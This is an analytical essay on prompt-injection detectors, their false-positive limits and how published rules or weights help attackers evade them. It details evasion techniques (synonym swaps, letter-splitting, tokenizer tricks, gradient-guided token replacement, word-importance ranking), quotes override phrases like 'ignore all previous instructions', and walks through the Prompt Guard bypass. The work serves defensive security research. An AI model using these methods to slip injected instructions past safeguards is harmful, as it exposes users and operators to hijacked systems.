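# Prompt-injection detection and evasion: how published detectors inform attackers

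## What a prompt-injection detector does and what an attacker can see of it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that passes text to a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into that text, hoping the model will follow them instead of the developer's or user's. A prompt-injection detector is a filter in front of this model, called the target model. It labels each incoming text as an injection or as benign, and blocks those it labels as injections. Some developers publish their detector's rules or weights (an open detector), while others withhold them and offer the detector only as a service (a closed detector). What an attacker gains from publication depends on what the detector computes and how many mistakes its operator can tolerate.

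The attack exploits how these applications assemble their input. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer writes a prompt *p*, such as a request to summarise a passage, the application appends data *d*, and the model receives both as one string. Nothing in the string reliably marks where the instructions stop. Programmers defend databases against older injection attacks by keeping code and data apart. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) points out that this remedy falls short here because both code and data are ordinary human language and the model tends to follow instructions wherever they appear.

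In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. Gakh and Bahsi built an assistant that answers questions about stored documents, then asked it in thousands of wordings to print its developer's private instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text where the application will fetch it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who uses a model to assess CVs, and a candidate who adds a line to their CV telling the model to call them the best fit. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described indirect injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. Both forms differ from a jailbreak, which aims to get past a model's safety training, whereas the line in the CV asks for nothing a content filter would object to.

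### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors apply rules to text. Vigil, one of three open-source packages that Gakh and Bahsi compared, checks the text against a set of regular expressions (search patterns that allow some variation in wording) and raises an alarm if any matches. Rebuff, another of the three, compares the text with a list of telltale phrases and measures how close the best match is.

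Both packages also store known attacks as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near one another. The detector converts each new text into an embedding and flags the text if the nearest stored attack is close enough. This can catch a rewording that no pattern matches, provided the store holds a similar attack.

Most published detectors are fine-tuned classifiers. A developer further trains a small language model on examples labelled "injection" or "benign" to estimate the probability that a new text is an injection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them, with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all small enough to run on every document an application reads.

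A large general-purpose model can do the same job without special training if prompted to. Rebuff sends the text to an OpenAI model with instructions to act as a security system and return a number between 0 and 1. Liu's judge model also sees the user's request, and answers whether the text tries to make the assistant do something else. Because the judge is also a language model, injected text can manipulate it too. Gakh and Bahsi found cases where GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, replied with the phrase the attacker had requested and gave no number.

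The last approach uses the target model's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes text. A small classifier, called a probe, can be trained to recognize the activations that accompany injected instructions. Liu cites work by Fomin, who trained such probes on 18 datasets and found that they were worse at separating attacks from benign text on a dataset left out of training. Only someone who runs the target model or has its weights can use this method.

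Operators often combine several of these. By default, Vigil raises its overall alarm only when three of its scanners agree. A few detectors rely instead on a hidden test, such as checking the model's reply for a random word that should never appear in it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nearly all of these designs reduce to one form. The detector computes a score *s*(*x*) for a text *x*, with higher scores meaning "more like an injection", and the operator picks a threshold *t*. The rule is:

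flag *x* if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

A list of patterns is the special case in which the score is either 0 or 1. Two numbers describe the detector's performance at a given threshold *t*. Recall is the share of injections that it flags, P(*s*(*x*) ≥ *t* | injection). Some papers, including *WAInjectBench* (2025), call this the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that it wrongly flags, P(*s*(*x*) ≥ *t* | benign). Lowering *t* never reduces either rate, so an operator who wants to catch more attacks may have to accept more false alarms.

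Gakh and Bahsi measured the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging benign prompts, using 11,000 prompts that extract hidden instructions and 1,000 benign ones. Vigil and the third package, LLM Guard, can both run a classifier from the security company Protect AI. In LLM Guard, which fixes the threshold at 0.92, the classifier caught 99.9% of the attacks and flagged 12.7% of the benign prompts. In Vigil, it caught 98.6% and flagged 5.0% at a threshold of 0.98, and caught 96.8% and flagged 1.4% at 0.999.

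These rates depend on both the detector and the text it is run on. Liu ran the same Protect AI classifier at a threshold of 0.5 on several kinds of harmless material. It flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the records that software tools return to an AI agent in the AgentDojo benchmark and 66.9% of those in another benchmark, τ-bench. The flagged records contained no instructions. PIGuard, a different open classifier, gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

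### Evasion, full attacks and the attacker's view

An injection evades the detector if its score falls below *t*. For the attack to succeed, the target model must also follow the injected instructions, which it often does not do. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) collected injections from live web pages and ran 5,200 trials, without a detector, in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. The models complied at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. If 60% of a set of injections evade the detector and the target model follows 8% of those, the attack succeeds in 60% × 8% = 4.8% of attempts. More carefully written injections may do much better than those currently found on web pages.

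The two requirements can also conflict. Swapping letters for look-alike symbols may hide a phrase from a filter, but the target model still has to understand it. For attacks of this type, Gakh and Bahsi used a single substitute for each letter so that the disguised prompts would work consistently, and they kept only prompts that had succeeded against their assistant. Many detector benchmarks don't test whether their attacks work. They use texts that someone labelled as attacks, so a text that the detector misses may have been harmless.

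How hard evasion is depends partly on what the attacker can observe, and three levels of access cover most cases:

- With white-box access the attacker holds the detector's code or weights. They can compute *s*(*x*) for any text on their own machine, as often as they like and without the operator knowing, and for a neural classifier they can also compute which changes to the text would lower the score.
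- With score access the attacker can submit texts and read the confidence number that comes back. A rewording that moves the score from 0.99 to 0.95 is still blocked, but the attacker learns that it helped.
- With label-only access the attacker submits texts and learns only whether the detector flagged each one.

LLM Guard and Vigil illustrate the lower two levels. LLM Guard compares the classifier's probability with a fixed threshold and returns 0 or 1, whereas Vigil returns the probability itself. An attacker who could only send texts to a server would have label-only access if it ran LLM Guard and score access if it ran Vigil. The difference adds no protection here, because anyone can download both packages and the classifier they use for free.

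A detector's labels are hard to hide even when everything else about it is secret. Jacob and colleagues say that a detector normally blocks the query and triggers a refusal, which a user attempting a direct injection can see. An attacker using indirect injection may see less. Someone who plants a line in a CV, for example, usually does not find out whether the employer's filter flagged it, unless they can get the same detector and test the line on it first.

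### Why the defender cannot simply flag more

Lowering a detector's threshold reduces missed attacks, but injections are so rare that false alarms limit how low it can go. Suppose an application reads 100,000 documents, of which 10 contain injections, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 9.5 injections on average. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 benign documents, which is about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

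In general, if π is the share of texts that are injections, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

When π is tiny, *F* dominates this expression and *R* hardly matters. In the example, perfect recall would catch only half an injection more and leave precision at about 1%. If the operator instead lowered the threshold, raising recall to 99% and doubling the false-positive rate, the detector would catch 0.4 more injections and raise 1,000 more false alarms. For half of all alarms to be real at 95% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

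Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even if a system detected every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. A prompt-injection detector usually blocks text automatically, so its false alarms make users' documents or tasks disappear.

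It is uncertain how rare injections are in practice, but Khodayari and colleagues have measured their frequency on the open web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The example above assumed injections were about twelve times as common, which favors the detector. The search would have missed injections in unusual wording, so the true figure is higher, and an application that attackers single out could face many more. Of the 27,860 phrase matches, only 12,075 were real injections. The rest were benign text from sources such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Most matches were false even though the phrases wrongly picked out only about nine pages per million, because real injections were so rare.

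False positives are more likely on long documents. A detector with limited capacity reads a long document in windows and flags the whole document if any window scores above the threshold. If each of *N* windows has a false-positive rate of *p*, and the windows are independent, the rate for the document is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) applies this formula to a 2,000-word document, which its detector splits into 402 windows, and finds that a 1% rate per window becomes 98% for the document. Windows from the same text are not independent, so the real rate is probably lower, but still too high. Agents have a similar problem because one task involves many tool outputs. In Liu's test on AgentDojo, the Protect AI classifier had a false-positive rate of 30.1% on single outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of tasks that contained no attack.

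Operators have to fix a tolerable false-positive rate first and accept whatever recall is left. At a rate of 0.1%, Jacob and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a prominent detector from Meta, caught 9.4% of the injections in their benchmark, while their own detector caught 65.3%. Their detector had trained on another portion of the same benchmark, and Liu's results suggest how much such overlap can inflate recall. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on a benchmark called BIPIA, whose texts also appear in its training data, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Recall can sometimes stay high at a low false-positive rate. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on agent-style inputs, caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench at the same 1% rate, though only 37.7% on BIPIA.

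### PIDS-Bench

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines how a detector's false-positive rate changes when benign text resembles an attack, as it does when people discuss security, write system prompts or ask how injections work. The benchmark has a main collection of 35,000 labelled English prompts, divided into sets for training, choosing thresholds and testing, and five additional "stress sets". One stress set holds 1,472 benign prompts about security and related subjects. Shire and Kim took 872 of these from three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, selecting them by topic rather than by whether a detector had flagged them, and wrote the other 600 to be as difficult as possible. Two annotators separately checked a sample of 200 and agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases. The other four stress sets contain disguised attacks, prompts from specialist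 fields such as law and medicine, prompts in unusual formats, and a more even mix of attack types.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the main collection: a simple statistical model that counts words and word pairs, and two fine-tuned classifiers, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa. They also tested four detectors released by others and, for reference, a short list of keyword rules. On the ordinary test prompts, DeBERTa's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.988 out of 1. Its false-positive rate was 1.2% on ordinary benign prompts and, with the threshold at 0.5, 31.4% on the 872 security-related prompts from public sources.

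The F1 score hides this because few of the benign prompts in the ordinary test resemble attacks, and because slightly more than half of the test prompts are injections, a proportion no real application would see. When Shire and Kim recalculated DeBERTa's precision for rarer attacks, it was 89.3% with one injection in ten prompts, 43.1% with one in a hundred, and 7.0% with one in a thousand.

They then looked for a better threshold, one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public security-related prompts. They trained each model five times and tried thresholds from 0 to 1. No threshold met both targets for any of their three trained detectors. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and the word-counting model reached 24.1%. One of the outside detectors, the Protect AI classifier,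 met the false-positive target with a rate of 8.3%, but its F1 was only 0.90.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a detector ranks texts from how well it decides which to block. DeBERTa ranks well on the ordinary test, where it scores a randomly chosen injection above a randomly chosen benign prompt more than 99% of the time. But it also gives high scores to many benign prompts that are related to security. In one training run, 62.8% of the benign stress set scored 0.1 or below and 32.1% scored 0.9 or above. Few prompts scored in between, so moving the threshold through the middle of the range changes almost nothing. Raising it enough to let the high-scoring benign prompts through also lets attacks through.

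Shire and Kim added 419 benign prompts full of security language to the training set. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public sources. They did not try adding examples that resemble the public prompts, so that second rate may be easier to reduce than it looks. They hypothesize that the detectors respond to words and sentence forms common to attacks and to talk about attacks. The results for the keyword rules lend this some support. The rules caught only 3.5% of injections in the ordinary test and raised no false alarms there, but they flagged 22.9% of the benign stress set.

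These percentages don't estimate what an operator would see in daily use, because Shire and Kim built the stress sets to expose weaknesses, and because how often users write about security varies a great deal between products such as a shopping assistant and a tool for software developers. The benchmark also has no target model behind the detectors, so it measures only evasion. Its attackers use six fixed types of attack, get no feedback and never revise a blocked text, whereas attackers who adapt to a detector tend to get far more past it. The disguised attacks, of which DeBERTa caught 98.7%, use kinds of disguise that were already in its training data.

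## Why a published detection rule shows how to avoid it

A detection rule specifies which texts it flags, and therefore which texts it lets through. Anyone who can read the rule can reword an injection until it no longer matches, and can confirm this on their own computer before sending it. Readable rules are the clearest case, but developers also publish other facts about their detectors that attackers can use.

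### What developers publish

Some publish the rules themselves. Vigil and Rebuff, two of the packages that Gakh and Bahsi compared, include their search patterns and telltale phrases in full, and research papers sometimes print theirs. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) lists ten regular expressions in an appendix, with the formula that turns them into a score for a document *d*:

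*s*(*d*) = 0.5 × *r*(*d*) + 0.5 × *c*(*d*).

Here *r*(*d*) is 1 if any of the ten patterns matches and 0 if none does. The other term, *c*(*d*), measures how close the document is to the nearest of eight example injections, with 1 for a perfect match. A document that matches no pattern therefore cannot score above 0.5. If an operator sets the threshold above that, an attacker can evade detection just by avoiding the ten patterns.

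Attackers can use a published threshold to learn how suspicious a text may look before the detector blocks it, and published exceptions to learn what makes a text look less suspicious. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a defence for AI agents that use outside tools. Its rule layer, whose details are public, has 93 regular expressions and flags a text if it recognises a type of injection or if a risk score between 0 and 100 exceeds 50. The layer also ignores weak signs of an attack when the text contains certain words common in ordinary programming work.

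Training data are a less direct guide to how a detector works. Lowd and Meek pointed out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that someone with the exact training data and settings of a naive Bayes filter, a simple statistical classifier, could work out the weight it gives to every word. Training data don't determine a neural network so exactly, but they show what kinds of text it has never learned from. PIGuard's collapse on agent tasks in Liu's tests suggests how useful that knowledge could be. If the developer also releases the weights, the attacker can compute every score directly.

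Benchmark results can show an attacker what kind of injection to write. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the pattern rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detection package, on three academic collections of attacks. The rules caught about 92% of injections that openly told the model to override its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract private data. They caught only about 37% of injections phrased like ordinary task requests, with rates ranging from 12% to 75% within that group.

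A design paper can help attackers even if it includes no code. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a filter that undoes common disguises, such as Base64 encoding and extra spaces, before it searches for phrases. An attacker who reads it learns which disguises would not work, but not the thresholds, because each operator can set their own.

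### Wordings and meanings

A regular expression allows only the variations its author thought of. One of the ten patterns in the intrusion-detection paper matches the word "ignore", then one of three qualifiers such as "previous", then one of three nouns in the singular or plural, for a total of 18 wordings. As printed, it doesn't allow two qualifiers in a row, so it would miss "ignore all previous instructions", the most common opening on the web pages that Khodayari and colleagues collected. The comparison with example injections might still catch it.

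The target model responds to what a sentence means in context, so it isn't limited to a list in this way. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) makes this point about injections hidden in programs that AI agents analyse. The original attack copied the markers that indicate whose turn it is to speak in a chat model's input. A pattern can find those exact markers, but a model may also accept imitations with different brackets or labels. These can vary without end, so the paper concludes that no finite set of patterns can cover them.

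Prompt-shield's results show how much the wording matters. Its rules caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which most attacks contained an explicit command to override the model's instructions. They caught 1 of 60 in a dataset from the company deepset, where most attacks are paraphrases.

A developer can try to cover more wordings by adding synonyms to the detector. Munirathinam did this by adapting a method from biology that finds related stretches in two protein sequences even after mutations. The detector stores 187 attack phrases and a substitution table with 15 groups of synonyms. It aligns each new text with the stored phrases, adding 3 points for an identical word and 2 for a synonym from the same group, and subtracting 1 for an unrelated word or a gap. A rewording made entirely of listed synonyms therefore scores two thirds as many points as an exact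 copy, and the detector flags texts above 0.6 on a normalised scale.

With this detector added, prompt-shield caught 14 of the 60 deepset attacks instead of 1. False alarms also rose from 3 to 13 on NotInject, a set of 339 benign prompts that contain words typical of attacks. For example, the synonym table treats "show" as a synonym of "reveal", so a request to show the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can look like an attack. Each synonym a developer adds matches more attacks but also more benign sentences, and because injections are rare, operators can't tolerate many false alarms.

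Rules can also describe what a text means. *AgentWatcher* (2026) includes plain-English rules for a language model to apply, one of which defines an injection as untrusted text with explicit commands to act outside the model's intended scope. Publishing such a rule helps attackers much less, since it lists no wording to avoid and nearly every injection has to do what it describes. An attacker would have to exploit mistakes in how the language model applies it. The broader rules bring back false alarms. One counts "excessive or irrelevant detail" that distracts the model as a sign of injection, which would apply to much ordinary email.

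### The argument in four premises

The claim that publishing a detector helps attackers get past it rests on four premises:

1. Attackers read what the developer has published, or use tools made by someone who has.
2. The detector misses some injections, and an attacker can find these misses cheaply.
3. An injection reworded to pass the detector still works on the target model.
4. The developer updates the detector more slowly than attackers reword their injections.

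Publishing a detection rule helps attackers only if the first three conditions all hold. If the fourth does not hold, publication still helps them, but only until the next update.

### Whether attackers read the rules

Most of the injections researchers have found on the web show no sign that their writers have studied a detector. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections across three sources and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The ten most common templates all tell the model to ignore or disregard earlier instructions, which is the first wording anyone would put on a list of phrases to detect. Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching an archive of the public web, where it found little sophistication and few signs that anyone was using the data-theft prompts security researchers had published in 2025. On this evidence, even a simple public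 rule would stop most injections on the web, because most of them are copied.

However, this evidence has a serious weakness. Both studies began by searching for typical injection phrases, so they would miss attackers who had read the public pattern lists and avoided those phrases. The results describe people who don't adapt, and we can't use them to estimate how many others do. Many of the people who wrote the injections also have no reason to care about detectors. In the largest of Khodayari and colleagues' three sources, 80.6% of the injections came from the websites' own operators, and common purposes across the dataset included protecting content from AI systems and identifying bots.

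Older research on software attacks gives a reason to expect that attackers will adapt little. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, analysed records of attacks on more than a million computers. For each version of a program, the great majority of attacks targeted the same vulnerability, and attackers kept using the same exploit for about two years before replacing it. How often new exploits appeared depended on how often users updated the software, not on when the vulnerability became known. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, attribute the delay to the large fixed cost of developing an exploit.

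This applies only partly to prompt injection. An attacker who wants to avoid work will keep using a copied phrase as long as it succeeds. But if many applications installed the same detector and the phrase stopped working, the attacker would have a reason to reword it, which takes far less effort than developing an exploit. One person could also reword it and share the new version. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, partly because attackers are starting to automate their work with AI agents. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious injections it found rose by 32%.

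So the first premise probably fails for most of the injections now on the web, but it is more plausible for an attacker who has chosen a particular target. The software developer Simon Willison has this kind of attacker in mind when he argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an adversary will look for the few that still work. The same filter would be very useful against people who copy prompts from each other. Security teams already deal with this difference. In Fraunhofer's *AMIDES detects new varieties of cyberattacks*, Rafael Uetz, who led a study of how to evade public detection rules, still calls such rules the most important way to detect attacks on company networks, but warns that they are no "magic bullet".

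### How cheaply an attacker can find the misses

The best evidence on public rules comes from *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023), in which Uetz, Herzog and colleagues examined Sigma, a large public collection of rules for finding intruders in an organisation's computer logs. They took all 292 rules that watch for suspicious programs starting on Windows. For each rule, they tried to carry out the malicious action, checked that the rule matched the resulting log entry, and then looked for another command that did exactly the same thing without matching the rule.

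Uetz and colleagues evaded 110 rules completely and another 19 in part, or 44% of the total. They suspected evasions for 51 more but could not confirm them. Simple changes were enough, such as adding characters that Windows ignores or reordering a command's options. They found these evasions by hand, with access to the rules. *Catch Me If You Can* (Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues, 2026) automates the search with a program that achieves the same effect through different Windows tools. The program found evasions for 72.9% of the rules of this type, compared with 37.6% for the earlier handmade set.

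Neither study shows how often real intruders do this. Uetz and colleagues looked for reliable data on evasions in practice and found none.

Lowd and Meek's work on spam allows a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains from publication. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters add up a weight for each word in a message and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can lower the total by adding words typical of legitimate email. Lowd and Meek calculated how many such words would get half of the blocked spam through, with the filters' false-positive rate at 10%.

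| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By comparing public texts with known spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| By testing words on the filter and keeping the first that help | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| By testing until the most helpful words emerge | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

A spammer with the published weights could sort the words by weight and get a list at least as good as the one in the bottom row, without sending any of the more than 60,000 test messages. With those weights, a spammer who could not test anything would have needed 29 words instead of 112, or 9 instead of 149.

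Secrecy made the attack harder but did not prevent it, since a spammer with no access to the filter could still make an educated guess about which words to add. The guess had to be good, because random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. The figures in the top row are for whichever of four text collections worked best against each filter. News articles worked best against naive Bayes but would have required 735 words against the other filter.

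For prompt-injection rules, the closest test is Munirathinam's own attack on the detector with the synonym table. He took 20 injections that tell a model to override its instructions and replaced every word listed in the table with an unlisted synonym. A script checked that no listed words remained. The detector flagged 19 of the 20 originals and none of the rewritten versions.

This test comes from a preprint by a single independent author and covers 20 inputs, one type of injection and one round of rewriting. It also tests the detector alone, whereas prompt-shield normally combines it with others that can catch what it misses. Still, the result follows almost directly from the design, because the detector gives an unlisted synonym the same score as any unrelated word, and an attacker can look up which synonyms are unlisted.

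On the deepset attacks, which weren't written with this detector in mind, prompt-shield missed 46 of 60 even with the synonym detector running. An attacker who simply paraphrased would therefore have had a fair chance of getting through without the substitution table. The table let an attacker choose a paraphrase and know beforehand that the detector would miss it, which matters most to someone who can only try once or can't see whether an attempt was blocked.

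Published exceptions can make evasion even easier. Another prompt-shield detector looks for changes in writing style within a document, which might indicate that a second author has added something. It skips texts below a minimum length stated in its code, because estimates of style are unreliable for short texts. Munirathinam took 20 injections that the detector had flagged and removed the surrounding document from each. This put them below the minimum length, so the detector skipped them all. The trick is less useful for indirect injection, where the attacker may not control how long the document is.

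### Whether a reworded injection still works

In the Sigma study, a rewritten command does exactly what the original did, which the researchers could check by running it. Words added to a spam email leave the advertisement intact. But a reworded injection is not guaranteed to have the same effect as the original, because the target model may respond differently to the new wording.

Munirathinam's test used rewritten injections that kept the meaning of the originals but did not run them on a target model, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Training may have made models more or less likely to obey certain phrases, so an unusual synonym could weaken the command. Attackers can take some reassurance from the prompts that worked on Gakh and Bahsi's assistant. Those prompts used five techniques, alone and in six combinations, which shows that many different wordings can achieve the same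 thing, including some that look very little alike. However, the assistant was an easy target because its instructions allowed it to "do anything" and did not require it to keep them private.

An attacker who can use the target model can test each rewording of an injection on it and keep those that work. For an indirect injection, the attacker may have to guess which model will read the text and how the application will present it. An attacker who can test can probably find a wording that avoids a published rule and still works, but the studies of rule evasion described here don't show how much less effective an injection becomes when it is rewritten to avoid the rule.

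### Who can change faster

Suppose a new wording evades a detector for *u* days until an update blocks it, and the attacker then needs *w* days to find another. If this repeats, the attacker has a working evasion for a share

*u* / (*u* + *w*)

of the time. With updates that take 14 days and rewording that takes one, the share is 93%. If secret rules meant that the attacker also needed 14 days, it would fall to 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how publication and slow updates reinforce each other: publication shortens *w*, and the benefit to the attacker is largest when *u* is long.

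Updates can work very well. Lowd and Meek simulated spammers who added up to 100 helpful words to each message. Depending on the filter and the word list, this reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and nearly 100%. After retraining on 5,000 more emails, in which the spam contained words from the same lists, both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The simulated spammers did not look for new words afterwards. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that the method depends on retraining faster than spammers can find new lists, which they "assume (and hope!)" is possible.

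Hotmail's users saw the spam that got through and volunteered to label it. Operators of prompt-injection detectors often lack this help. If an AI assistant obeys an instruction hidden on a web page, the user may never notice, and then the operator has no new example to train on.

Phrase lists are harder to repair than statistical filters. Sigma's large community continually revises its rules, but Uetz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to fix the evadable ones by adding every variation. They instead trained a classifier to recognise log entries that resemble the rules without matching them. It caught 70% of their 512 evasions, with no false alarms on four weeks of data from a company network. A leading detector of such evasions, when set to raise no false alarms, caught only 22.7% of Shoaib and colleagues' automated rewritings.

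Attackers can also read an update to an open-source detector as soon as its maintainers release it, while each operator still has to install it. Some projects stop releasing updates. Rebuff's developers archived the project in May 2025, according to Munirathinam, so anyone still running it relies on a list of phrases that the developers no longer maintain.

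## What attackers can do with published weights

Anyone who has a neural classifier's weights, the millions of numbers that make up its rule, can run the classifier and reword an injection until it passes. A neural classifier has no list of patterns to read, and nobody can tell by looking at the weights which sentences will pass, but testing rewordings is nearly as useful to an attacker as reading such a list would be.

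### Testing in private

Anyone who downloads a detector's weights can test attacks on it without the developer seeing. In *Tokenization Confusion*, the security engineer Adam Chester (2025) describes trying Prompt Guard 2, which Meta had just released, to pass the time on a transatlantic flight. He needed only a couple of lines of code to run it and was soon giving it one prompt after another. Meta's download page, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, asks for a full name, date of birth and organisation, so the company may know who has a copy, but it doesn't learn what they do with it. The operator of a closed detector, by contrast, receives every test as a request, so it can notice when a customer keeps sending near-copies of the same attack and block the account.

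This matters because most rewordings fail. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of getting past the detector, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* rewordings gets past is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 95% for 300 rewordings. An attacker who tried all 300 against a live service would set off about 297 alarms. If they test the rewordings on their own computer first, the operator gets no alarms and receives only the version that the detector misses.

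The attempts also take very little time. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), Meta's paper on Prompt Guard 2, reports that the larger of the detector's two versions classifies 512 tokens (words or parts of words) in 92.4 milliseconds on an A100, a processor common in data centres. That is about 39,000 tests an hour. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers sent up to 69,000 test messages to find the words that helped them most, and an attacker with a local copy of Prompt Guard 2 could run as many tests in under two hours.

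The weights also let an attacker calculate which change to try next. A classifier converts each token into an embedding and computes the score *s* from these lists of numbers. Calculus gives the gradient ∇*s*, which describes how the score responds to a small change in each number at a given position. Replacing token *a* with token *b* at that position should change the score by about

(*e*_b − *e*_a) · ∇*s*,

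where *e*_a and *e*_b are the two embeddings. One run through the network and back yields this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. The estimate is rough, because swapping a word is not a small change, so attack programs use it to pick promising candidates, test those properly, keep the best and start again.

An attacker can't learn from private tests what threshold an operator has chosen or what other filters the application uses. Meta also advises developers to fine-tune Prompt Guard 2 on text from their own application. If an operator does this, the attacker no longer has the detector's exact weights, and the public version becomes a surrogate detector, a stand-in that may not make the same mistakes.

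### Disguised characters and influential words

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A detector and its target model often have different tokenizers, and they usually differ in size and training. An attacker can exploit these differences by altering the text, for instance by adding invisible characters, substituting look-alike letters or breaking up words. The detector may then receive fragments that were rare in its training data, while the target model can still interpret the text correctly.

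Small detectors in front of large models are the most exposed. Chester tested a prompt that Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter detector, scored as 99.7% likely to be an attack. After he shortened the prompt and broke up its key words, the detector scored it as 98.9% likely to be safe, while OpenAI's much larger o3 could still interpret it. But Chester thought operators were more likely to put Prompt Guard 2 in front of small models that they ran themselves, and those models might also fail to interpret the broken words.

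Disguise is not always necessary, because a classifier's score can depend heavily on a few words. To find them, an attacker deletes one word at a time from a text *x* and notes how far the score falls:

importance of word *w* = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*).

Suppose a detector gives a 40-word injection a score of 0.98. If deleting one word lowers the score to 0.55 and deleting any other barely changes it, the attacker knows which word to replace. Ranking all the words this way takes 41 tests, one for the original text and one for each deletion, or less than four seconds at Prompt Guard 2's speed. Programs for word-level attacks start with the highest-ranked word and try synonyms or misspellings, continuing down the ranking until the label changes.

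Chester ran a similar analysis with a ready-made tool that uses the weights and found that two words, both typical of commands to override earlier instructions, strongly influenced Prompt Guard 2's label. This fits Shire and Kim's hypothesis that detectors respond to the vocabulary of attacks. Closed classifiers can have the same weakness, and an attacker can rank words by querying one, but the operator then receives every query.

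### The Prompt Guard case

Meta released the first Prompt Guard in July 2024, alongside its Llama 3.1 language models. Later that month, the security company Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, published a way to bypass it. According to its *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024), the company found the flaw by comparing Prompt Guard's weights with those of the model Meta built it from.

That model was mDeBERTa, which Microsoft had published, so anyone could obtain the numbers from before and after Meta's training. For each token that the two models shared, Robust Intelligence calculated the mean absolute error between its embeddings,

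(1/*d*) Σ |*a*_i − *b*_i|,

where *a* is the token's embedding in Meta's model, *b* its embedding in Microsoft's, and *d* the length of both lists. A larger value means that training changed the token more. The average was tiny, below 0.0003, but tokens differed. Words such as "poem" and "news" had changed relatively much, as had terms related to security, whereas single letters of the English alphabet had hardly changed at all.

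Fine-tuning changes a token's embedding mainly when the token occurs in the training examples, so the comparison suggests that Meta's examples contained few words split into separate letters. This did not yet prove that such text would evade the detector, because training had also changed the rest of the network.

Robust Intelligence tested Prompt Guard on 450 harmful prompts, all of which it flagged. The company then altered the prompts so that the detector would process them letter by letter, and it flagged only one. The method needed no gradients, only a few lines of code that altered every prompt in the same way.

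The experiment tested only evasion. Robust Intelligence asserts that language models understand the altered text but doesn't report how often any model obeyed it. It also reports no results for benign prompts, so Prompt Guard's perfect score before the alteration doesn't show that it could tell attacks from ordinary text.

It is hard to say how much the published weights contributed. Splitting words into letters is an obvious trick, and someone who could only send queries might have tried it early on. Robust Intelligence used the weights to work out where to look and to measure the effect on hundreds of prompts without Meta's involvement. The weights also helped the defence, since Robust Intelligence reported the flaw to Meta, which began working on a fix.

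Prompt Guard 2 followed nine months later, in April 2025. Its tokenizer removes all spaces before dividing the text, so letters that an attacker has spaced out rejoin into words. Meta also expanded the training data with attacks that testers had used against earlier versions, and changed the training objective to penalise overconfidence on benign prompts.

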